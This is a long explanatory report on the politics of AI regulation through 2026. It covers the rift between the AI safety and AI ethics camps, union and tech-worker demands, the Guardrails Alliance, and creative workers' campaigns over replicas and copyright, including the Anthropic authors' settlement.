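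Bristow and colleagues think the deepest disagreement is about how likely uncontrollable AI is. If the chance is negligible, as many AI ethics advocates believe, money spent on the problem is wasted and AI companies' interest in it looks like marketing. If the chance is several percent, neglecting it looks reckless. The case for calling the chance negligible has weakened since 2023, as AI systems have become more autonomous. But agreeing on the odds would not end the dispute, because the safety camp mostly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to people who are already worst off. Two people who both put the chance at 5% could still disagree about whether to fund research on controlling future systems or legal help for people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm.

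### Whether talk of extinction distracts

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Such talk supposedly attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for any of these steps. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that politicians neglect present harms. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, for which this conclusion is convenient. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that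 some distraction is possible, because certain measures help with only one kind of risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that directly test part of the charge. They ran between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one with Americans and Britons. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

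Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly held up, and people rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result favored the critics: in the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

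A much smaller survey suggests that concern about AI safety and concern about bias may support each other, though with only 82 respondents the evidence is weak. Respondents who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about bias. Those who answered questions about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias than those who answered the safety questions second.

This evidence covers only what individuals think shortly after reading or answering something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A foundation with a fixed budget can move a grant from bias to biological weapons even if the public worries about both as much as before. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organizations and steady or growing search interest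 in the subject, but nobody can observe how much money those organizations would have received without the competition. The narrower complaint about funders and officials could therefore still be true.

### How rarely the two research fields work together

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics out of 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers contained keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about half if safety and ethics specialists chose partners at random.

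The fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests, however, because 51% of these authors had used keywords from both. The figure seems to leave them out, since it exactly matches the paper's separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if one counts only collaborations between specialists. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence has little to do with the quarrel between the fields. Their better evidence that specialists keep apart is that a chain of five coauthors or fewer connects only 16.9% of pairs from different fields, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

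### Four ways to handle the disagreement

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways the safety and ethics camps deal with each other. In "radical confrontation," they try to discredit one another, as some did in 2023. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it also hardens positions and drives newcomers away. "Disengagement" means avoiding the dispute, for instance by sticking to technical work, which leaves each side with a caricature of the other. In "compartmentalized coexistence," people attend the same conference but sit on separate panels, or agree that one group will handle fairness and the other alignment. Problems that involve both can get lost. "Critical bridging" means stating differences openly while working together where that is possible, for example by designing an evaluation jointly.

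Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor bridging the two fields, starting with shared problems before trying to reconcile communities or worldviews. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Researchers in both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often for different purposes. Ethics researchers want to explain a model's decision so that someone can answer for a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. The two groups could still develop some of the same tools. Each field also has methods that the other lacks. Ethics researchers often involve the people whom a system affects, and safety researchers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

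Shared topics show that cooperation is possible, but not that it would reduce the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave out funding and ideology, which caused much of the anger in 2023. They also accept that confrontation may be better when a compromise would let companies look responsible without changing anything. A coalition behind a bill may need only coexistence until the partners have to decide what an auditor should test.

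### The argument that both camps face the same companies

Some people in the safety camp have argued since 2023 that the dispute about the nature of AI doesn't matter politically. If language models are stochastic parrots, they argue, companies are using the promise of superintelligence to excuse the harm their products already do. If superintelligence is near, the same companies are risking everyone's lives without asking. Either way, a few firms make decisions for the rest of the world, so both camps should want to slow research, deflate the hype, and use competition law, liability and copyright suits to limit the companies' power.

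A related argument is that the camps need not agree on the odds of catastrophe if the law makes developers show they have taken reasonable precautions. If a catastrophe is as far-fetched as critics believe, developers should have little trouble showing it. European politics offers some support for this view. Some members of the European Parliament doubted the pause letter's warnings about extinction but still responded with a letter of their own, which may have sped up work on the AI Act.

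The main objection to the alliance is that groups with a common opponent may still want different policies. Some safety advocates have wanted only a few developers to build advanced AI, because they would be easier to monitor and less likely to race. AI ethics advocates see that concentration of power as one of the main harms. Keeping advanced chip production out of developing countries might slow dangerous projects, but it would deepen global inequality. A government that took the risk of extinction seriously might also restrict civil liberties in ways that look outrageous to anyone who thinks the risk is tiny. Defenders of the alliance reply that competition law and taxes can offset concentration. That may work for ordinary market power, but it is harder to see how it would work if the safety policy itself limits who may build the technology.

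Members of a coalition become less honest if they stop saying things that their allies would find strange. But allies know things that safety advocates don't, such as how a flawed system affects people who cannot appeal its decisions.

### Laws that both camps can support

The easiest measures to agree on give outsiders information about the companies, though the details can still divide the camps.

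| Measure | What AI ethics advocates could use it for | What AI safety advocates could use it for | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Finding bias and privacy violations | Finding dangerous abilities or a tendency to escape oversight | What auditors test, and at which companies |
| Incident reports | Tracing wrongful arrests and unfair decisions | Learning from near misses before a disaster | How serious an incident must be |
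| Whistleblower protection | Shielding employees who expose discrimination | Shielding employees who expose skipped safety tests | Which disclosures the law covers |
| Liability | Compensation for people harmed now | A reason for developers to take care | Which harms count, and who has to pay |

A law that covers only the largest developers and only catastrophic incidents, as California's SB 53 does, would not help AI ethics advocates learn about a small firm whose software unfairly rejects tenants. They have little reason to put effort into such a law unless it also covers some of the harms they study.

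A licensing system that leaves advanced AI to a few companies would probably divide AI ethics and safety advocates, as would strict limits on open-weight models, which many independent researchers rely on. AI ethics advocates would lose nothing from a ban on superintelligence if it is a fantasy, but supporting the ban would lend credibility to claims about superintelligence that they regard as advertising. Safety advocates have no reason to oppose bans on police use of facial recognition, but these bans do almost nothing to prevent loss of control over AI.

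### Relations in 2026

The safety and ethics camps can now meet through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its second conference in 2026. Roytburg and Miller presented their study there and noted that even the association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the abstracts of safety papers have grown more similar to those of ethics papers over the years, though they suspect that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change.

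Political contacts have grown as well. The AI Now Institute campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and its cofounder Meredith Whittaker signed a joint declaration with safety advocates in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, whose letter started the quarrel of 2023, now warns about "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions," a complaint its critics were making then. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still describe tensions that increasingly surface in public debates and AI governance. Cooperation in 2026 mostly looks like what they call compartmentalized coexistence, in which people sign the same text but otherwise work separately.

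## Labor unions and organized tech workers

AI ethics researchers can bring evidence to a coalition, but unions command many more votes. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, represents 15 million workers in 65 unions, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), has 1.8 million members (Sparks, 2026). The Teamsters, best known for organizing truck drivers, have more than 1.3 million, according to Godoy. Still, unions need allies too, because only about 10% of American workers belong to one. People's World's *AFL-CIO lays out most ambitious union organizing targets ever* describes that share as barely above its historic low.

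Unions can strike, and they can negotiate contracts with limits on AI that bind employers even if Congress does nothing. Unions also have lawmakers' attention. In March 2026, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) urged House Democrats to promote safeguards for workers after the party launched an AI commission. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, led a letter asking the Trump administration to include unions in AI policy (Office of Senator Kelly, *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*).

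### What unions want

At its June 2026 convention, the AFL-CIO set out its position in a resolution, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, which lists eight principles, beginning with stronger bargaining rights and limits on harmful uses of AI at work. The federation also wants worker-protection laws in every state and a better safety net for people who lose their jobs, and it wants employers to bargain over AI. Its Tech Institute is developing federal proposals with the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions. Their first brief dealt with unemployment insurance, and their second was the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

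At the convention, speakers attacked software that monitors employees ("bossware") and prices that companies set using people's personal data. But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) found leaders unwilling to support a moratorium on data centers, which construction unions want to build. Most unions expect AI to spread and want a share of the gains. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers has called for a 32-hour work week, and Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) notes that some AI enthusiasts also think this is possible.

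The AFT, a teachers' union, has gone further in some respects. Its resolution *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in July 2026, supports a "tech tax" on AI profits and data centers and a right for workers to refuse unsafe or untested AI systems without punishment. It would also keep AI products for students out of elementary schools.

The Teamsters want laws that require a person in self-driving vehicles. They and their allies twice got a bill through California's legislature that would have banned self-driving trucks without a human aboard, but Governor Newsom vetoed it both times. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill, as Tech Policy Press reports. Both governors are Democrats, so union support doesn't guarantee success even in the party closest to labor. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told the Teamsters in June 2026 that Congress should stop self-driving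 trucks from replacing commercial drivers, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

### Where jobs and catastrophic risk overlap

A union can accept any AI system that doesn't threaten its members' jobs, even if the system is dangerous in other ways. Safety rules may not protect any jobs, since a model that refuses to help with biological weapons and reliably follows its operators' instructions could still replace an entire accounting department, and might do so faster because employers trust it.

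| Measure | Effect on jobs | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver in every self-driving truck | Keeps drivers employed | Almost none |
| Bargaining before an employer adopts AI | Can slow or prevent replacement | Small, because the developer has already trained the model |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Replace lost income, but save few jobs | None |
| Weapons-related tests before release | Almost none | Could stop a dangerous release |
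| Whistleblower protection | Shields employees who report abuses at work | Shields employees who report skipped safety tests |
| Limits on training more capable models | Delay replacement by future models, but not by existing ones | Give researchers more time to learn how to control AI |

A slowdown in AI development offers the most to both unions and AI safety advocates. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Philosophy of AI* that worker movements may be the most effective path to human survival. The policies they have in mind include temporary moratoria that allow time for safety research. Workers who fear being replaced have an immediate reason to support a slowdown, even if they don't believe AI could cause human extinction.

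American unions mostly ask for different things than AI safety advocates do. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, has called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous," but the federation's remedies concern how employers use AI and who profits from it. If companies offered job guarantees and a shorter work week, many unions could drop their objections while the companies kept training stronger models.

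Safety researchers could also take up labor's concerns. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, a position paper, criticizes the field for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks while neglecting AI's effects on people's livelihoods. It recommends broad support for workers during the AI transition. Adopting that agenda would make safety groups better partners for unions, but they would have to devote some of their small staff and budget to problems that labor economists already understand better.

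### Union demands rarely mention catastrophe

The AFL-CIO's resolution attacks "untested and potentially dangerous technologies" and warns about threats to safety and democracy, but does not address extinction or loss of control. The AFL-CIO used the phrase "existential risks" in a statement about a press conference at the California State Capitol to mean risks to workers, whose jobs, rights and freedoms it wanted states to protect. The AFT comes somewhat closer to concerns about extinction and loss of control, since it opposes the unrestricted use of AI in warfare and wants humans to remain accountable for AI. But the "AI safety" standards in its resolution are for products that schools buy.

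In April 2026, the AFL-CIO, its Tech Institute, the AFT and 37 other organizations wrote to Congress about AI and workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* lists Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both work on AI safety legislation, among the signers. The letter covers discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and economic insecurity, but not catastrophic risk.

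The safety groups still had something to gain from signing. The letter calls for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling," which would let states go further and protect California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Unions had already opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. This position could later divide unions and safety advocates if the advocates want to give up state laws in exchange for strong federal rules on frontier models. Unions would have little reason to agree unless the federal law also protected workers.

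Labor leaders have supported AI safety advocates in return mainly by appearing at events. AFT president Randi Weingarten and several other labor leaders agreed to speak at a Future of Life Institute event in September 2026. In an interview for *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), Weingarten wanted elected officials to make safety as important as innovation. Asked about solutions, though, Weingarten pointed to an agreement with Microsoft about student data and transparency for teachers.

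### The Guardrails Alliance

The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, brings together unions and AI safety advocates. The progressive organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched it in June 2026 with backing from tech workers and unions. According to Blavity, it had raised about $5 million and hoped to raise at least $15 million more, far less than its main opponent, the industry's Leading the Future. The Alliance spent $250,000 supporting Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who centered his congressional campaign on AI safety but lost the primary.

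In October, the Alliance turned to the general election. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group would spend $1.2 million on ads against three candidates Leading the Future had backed: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California. The same day, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter in which Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations.

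"Safety" has a wide meaning in this campaign. The Guardrails Alliance web page *Who we are* lists AI safety researchers among the group's members, alongside union members, parents and progressives. It discusses jobs, children, democracy and data centers but doesn't mention loss of control. A candidate could address most of these concerns with one law on chatbots for minors and another on workplace surveillance. Safety researchers gain political influence through the Alliance, but they would have to make sure that the promises it enforces include testing or audits.

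### Leicht's dilemma, tested against 2026

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025), Leicht predicted that jobs would come to dominate AI politics, because people notice and vote on job losses that affect them or their neighbors, and politicians have decades of practice promising to protect jobs. Proposals with no obvious connection to employment would therefore struggle to get attention. Leicht thought this left AI safety advocates with three options.

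Safety advocates could ally with incumbents, by which Leicht meant workers and industries that AI threatens to displace. They did this in 2024, when they sought the actors' union's support for SB 1047. Such an alliance could win support for a slowdown, but it would make it harder to persuade the pro-technology officials around President Trump to support safety. Advocates could instead ally with the disruptors, who share their belief that AI will transform the world, but a backlash over jobs could then hurt both groups. Or they could stay out of the conflict and propose technical policies to everyone. Politicians might then never care enough to pass anything expensive, and a few safety groups that took sides anyway could ruin the others' reputation for neutrality.

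The prediction about partisan exposure has held up fairly well. Safety groups signed the April letter accusing the Trump administration of "corporate capture," and Thomas launched the Guardrails Alliance with a warning about an "autocratic takeover" by the administration and the technology sector. Either statement gives officials grounds to treat AI safety as part of the opposition. But the conflict over jobs is less partisan than that suggests. Hawley sides with the Teamsters, Republicans with presidential ambitions have grown more critical of AI, and the Future of Life Institute put Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, on the same program. Recruiting people in both parties who feel threatened is a way to take Leicht's first option with less partisan exposure.

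Leicht was less accurate in predicting that jobs would crowd out all other concerns about AI. By September 2026, security breaches involving AI had brought loss of control back into the news, and leaders of the largest AI companies were endorsing a slower pace of development. Voters worried about children, mental health and electricity costs as well as jobs. Jobs did crowd out other concerns in the unions' own documents, and this would affect a safety group most if it joined the unions.

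The larger fight over jobs may still be ahead. In an August 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht expected legislators to wait for the midterm results and then feel compelled to act in 2027. Even a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment could become politically explosive if it fell on young graduates, because so many voters have children hoping for the same careers. But Leicht warns in *AI & Jobs* that existing ideas for dealing with job losses are inadequate. If legislators adopt them anyway, safety advocates could use up their best political opportunity on laws that help neither workers nor safety.

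### Unions can also deal with the companies directly

A union can win concessions from an AI company without a coalition. In September 2026, after months of negotiations, the American Federation of Teachers and its New York City affiliate announced a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" with Microsoft. Any American school can add its terms to a contract with the company, according to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*. The terms protect student data from use in AI training and give educators information about the technology. If a company breaks the terms, districts can cancel the contract and seek damages, Fortune (2026) reports.

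This gave teachers enforceable rules sooner than Congress was likely to. But a school contract doesn't affect how Microsoft tests its most capable models, because a customer has leverage only over what it buys. A union that already has its protections might also put less effort into getting a law passed. Weingarten has said the AFT will keep pressing for state and federal standards, and it was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Education Week (2026). Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the unions in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* but objected that the job should never have fallen to them.

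AI companies also fund some union programs. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back the AFT's National Academy for AI Instruction, a $23 million program that trains teachers to use AI, according to Windows Report's *National Academy for AI Instruction launches with Backing from AFT, UFT, Microsoft*. Even with this funding, Weingarten called for tight limits on student use of AI in May 2026, less than a year after the program launched. According to People's World, an earlier agreement with Microsoft gave the AFL-CIO training for its members and a promise that the company would stay neutral when its employees tried to unionize. Unions have good reasons to accept such offers, and safety advocates have nothing comparable to give them.

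### Employees of the AI companies

The people who build AI have become a workers' movement whose power comes from the scarcity of top researchers, rather than from numbers as in most unions. These researchers are hard to replace, and some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that AI executives have to embrace regulation to keep them.

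On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171.

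The letter is almost the opposite of a union document. Its signers discuss the automation of their own profession but do not mention layoffs or pay. They also had their employers' support, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The letter is therefore weak evidence of workers forcing management to act, but it does show that top scientists at several competing companies are concerned about control.

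The companies' leaders soon went beyond the letter. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland welcomed Amodei's second essay, published in November, but complained that Amodei rarely mentioned international coordination, which the employees had requested. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough.

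Employees have had clearer success in opposing their own bosses' politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). In September 2026, Brockman dropped plans to give the remaining $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the staff pressure behind the decision. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI employees' own political donations had already favored Anthropic's side.

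Employees also take some credit for OpenAI's support of a transparency bill in Illinois and its last-minute support of an auditing bill in California. AI safety advocates have demanded transparency and auditing for years. OpenAI attributes its positions to the rapid progress of its technology, and its executives had other reasons to change course, including public anger and a belief that some regulation was inevitable.

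On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the firings were justified, they show how vulnerable individual employees are. A famous researcher can find another job within days, but a less prominent colleague who sees that a safety test was skipped depends much more on whistleblower laws.

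## Creative workers and rights holders

Hollywood's unions are much smaller than the Teamsters or the teachers' unions, but the public knows many of their members by name, and they began fighting over AI earlier than most workers. In 2023, screenwriters and actors went on strike, partly over how studios would use AI. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* describes AI as perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending the actors' strike, which lasted 118 days. In 2024, more than a hundred film and television figures endorsed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk, which is still the clearest case of artists supporting such legislation.

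### What performers, authors and catalog owners would settle for

Creative workers and the companies that own their work often sign the same letters, but they want different things from AI developers, so a deal that satisfies one group may do nothing for the other.

Performers want control over their voices and faces. Since the 2023 strike, studios have had to get a performer's informed consent to create a digital replica and to pay for its use, as The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) explains. California added two laws in 2024. According to SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, AB 2602 requires informed consent for replicas, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers.

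SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract adds more limits on digital replicas. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) reports that producers may not use replicas to replace striking performers and need a business reason to scan someone. The terms are weaker for "synthetic performers," which AI generates without copying a particular actor. Producers say only that they don't intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless the performers bring "significant additional value." Of the members who voted, 91% approved the contract, but turnout was only 19%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

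Authors and visual artists object that developers trained models on their work without asking. They want to know which works developers used, and then to be paid or to refuse permission. In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025), the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors sponsored AB 412, a California bill to make developers more open about the copyrighted material in their training data.

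Screenwriters have less control, because a studio can license their scripts to an AI developer. Under the contract the Writers Guild of America negotiated this year, a studio must notify the guild if it licenses scripts for a commercial system (WGA 2026). The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including pay for the writers, but the contract doesn't guarantee them a share of the money.

Record labels, publishers and studios already make money by licensing their large catalogs, so an AI developer can become one more customer. When the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025, Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, argued that respect for human creativity was essential to winning the AI race, which many AI safety advocates want to end. A label that received a share of a developer's revenue would have a financial reason to want the developer to grow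 faster.

Licensing training data determines who gets paid but doesn't change what the model can do. A model that learned chemistry from lawfully purchased textbooks could help someone build a weapon just as well as one that learned from pirated copies. Payment could therefore resolve the dispute for most catalog owners and many authors without reducing the risks that concern safety advocates. It would not satisfy artists who refuse to sell at any price, or actors and illustrators who expect AI to take their jobs regardless of how the developer got its data. These groups are more likely to remain allies of safety advocates, but they also have the least money.

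### The Hollywood letter for SB 1047

On September 24, 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) also lists Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay and Pedro Pascal among the signers. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, signed too. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. By then, its sponsors counted more than 180 artists in their coalition, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024).

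There is good reason to think the support was sincere. Newsom had signed the two replica bills a week earlier, so the signers had already won their main demand. They thanked him for those laws but wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone." A person in contact with the signers, quoted by The Verge, said that one of them wrote the letter. SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly about subjects such as replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and had never before backed an AI bill unrelated to its industry.

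The union's own letter to Newsom reflected mixed motives. It described SB 1047's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but cited deepfake pornography of union members and the theft of their likenesses as evidence of the danger, and the bill would have done little about either of those harms. The comedian Adam Conover supported the bill while dismissing much of the talk about a robot uprising as marketing.

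Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, took such statements as proof that the actors cared little about catastrophic risk and would support anything that "hurts AI." He urged AI safety advocates to seek a compromise with technology optimists and avoid an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* quotes Ball at length and answers him. In it, Scott Alexander agreed that the union seemed willing to support almost any law against AI, but thought the stars' letter showed a more specific concern about extinction. He also noted that a few people in show business were already close to the movement, such as the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a longtime effective altruist.

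Alexander thought safety advocates should compare what each possible ally offered and take the better deal. Advocates had already weakened SB 1047 to satisfy the technology industry, he argued, and most of the industry fought it anyway. That is a fair answer to Ball's offer of compromise, but it doesn't remove the risk Ball described, that a movement whose allies simply dislike AI will come to seem anti-AI itself.

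Newsom had supporters on both sides of the debate over SB 1047. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and several other signers had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. But the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to fight the recall, apparently lobbied against the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten. After Newsom signed the replica bills with union leaders at his side, some of SB 1047's celebrity supporters felt that he had "played them" by making it look as if he had done everything they wanted on AI.

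On September 19, a group of organizations wrote to Newsom in support of both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on training data transparency. The letter is on the website of NAVA (2024), the voice actors' association. Even when groups ask for several bills together, a governor decides on each one separately, and can please artists with a law on replicas or training data that would burden AI developers much less than a law on catastrophic risk.

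### Tennessee's musicians and state AI laws

Musicians have unusual influence in Tennessee, where the recording business is a source of jobs and local pride. In 2024, the state passed the ELVIS Act, which protects artists against AI imitations of their voices and likenesses. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas promoted a federal moratorium on state AI laws that put the act at risk. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated with Cruz over a five-year version with protections for artists but then withdrew her support. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

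The music industry quickly thanked Blackburn. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* quotes praise from Glazier and from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of performers, songwriters, labels and others. Cruz complained that "outside interests" had opposed a deal that protected artists. It is hard to tell how much the industry's lobbying changed Blackburn's mind, because she also cared about children's safety, and 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the moratorium.

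In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators*, Blackburn (2025) named copyright infringement, voice cloning and sexual abuse images as reasons to let states act. She did not mention extinction or loss of control. AI safety advocates still benefited, because the moratorium on state AI laws could have kept California from enforcing SB 53, which it passed that September. Artists and safety advocates each had, or hoped soon to have, a state law to defend, so they did not need to agree on anything else.

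A federal law could divide musicians and safety advocates. Blackburn wants states to keep their powers until Congress passes national rules that override state ones, and one of her examples is the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized replicas. If Congress passed it, musicians would be protected in every state and have much less reason to defend the states' authority over AI, so safety advocates would have to protect SB 53 without them.

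### Whether settlements cooled the alliance

Authors have won the most money so far. They sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books to develop its Claude models, and a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026, as Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book. The judge rejected some authors' objections that this was too little, according to CADE Project's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors* (2026).

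Most rights holders wanted the money from the Anthropic settlement. They filed claims for 91% of the eligible books (440,490 of 482,460), whereas Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class actions averages less than 10%. This suggests that few were holding out for a right to refuse. Still, publishers filed some of the claims, and an author can accept $3,000 and keep campaigning against AI companies.

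The case was awkward for the alliance because Anthropic is the developer with the closest ties to AI safety advocates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most influential donors. The company had also given SB 1047 cautious support, which put it on the same side as the actors. Writers who see Anthropic mainly as a pirate might reasonably wonder how hard safety advocates would push it.

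There is little sign so far that payments and contracts have driven artists away. SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, about six months after the authors settled with Anthropic and while the union was still negotiating with the studios. But the settlement did not pay actors, so their union's endorsement is a poor test of its effect. The new Hollywood contracts may matter more. They last four years, and once AI is no longer a subject of bargaining, union leaders may find it harder to keep members interested in laws unrelated to their work.

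### Copyright as a brake on AI

Some AI safety advocates see copyright as a way to slow AI development. Developers need enormous amounts of text, images and sound, and asking each owner for permission would take years. Developers have also argued that paying for all of it would bankrupt them. At a California hearing covered by Politico in December 2025, the game artist Brendan Mauro asked why developers' right to avoid bankruptcy should come before artists' right to do the same. If developers are right about the cost, a strict licensing rule would halt much of their training, which many safety advocates would welcome. Copyright owners also have standing to sue, which safety advocates usually lack.

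The Anthropic case shows that copyright may do little to slow a rich company. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training AI on legally acquired books is fair use, meaning that a developer needs no permission, but that piracy is not, according to Record of Record's *Bartz v. Anthropic fairness hearing* (2026). If Anthropic had bought one copy of each of the 482,460 books at $30 apiece, it would have spent about $14.5 million, or 1% of what it later agreed to pay. Under that ruling, a developer can avoid a similar bill by buying books instead of pirating them.

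Other judges may disagree with Alsup, and Congress could require licenses. At $3,000 a book, the same library would cost each developer about $1.4 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay that much, but a university or a small open-source project could not. A licensing rule might therefore leave fewer companies able to train advanced models, which would revive the dispute between safety and ethics advocates over concentrated power.

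Copyright covers the wording of a scientific article but not the facts in it, so strict enforcement would hurt a music generator more than a model that helps design viruses. A rule that let owners refuse permission would slow developers more than one that only made them pay, but only while owners kept refusing, and the Anthropic claims suggest that most would sell. Copyright looks weak as a policy against catastrophe and is better understood as a way to compensate people, with some delay as a side effect. Disclosure rules such as AB 412 might do more for safety if legislators extended them beyond copyrighted works, because auditors could then check whether developers had trained a model on dangerous biological data.

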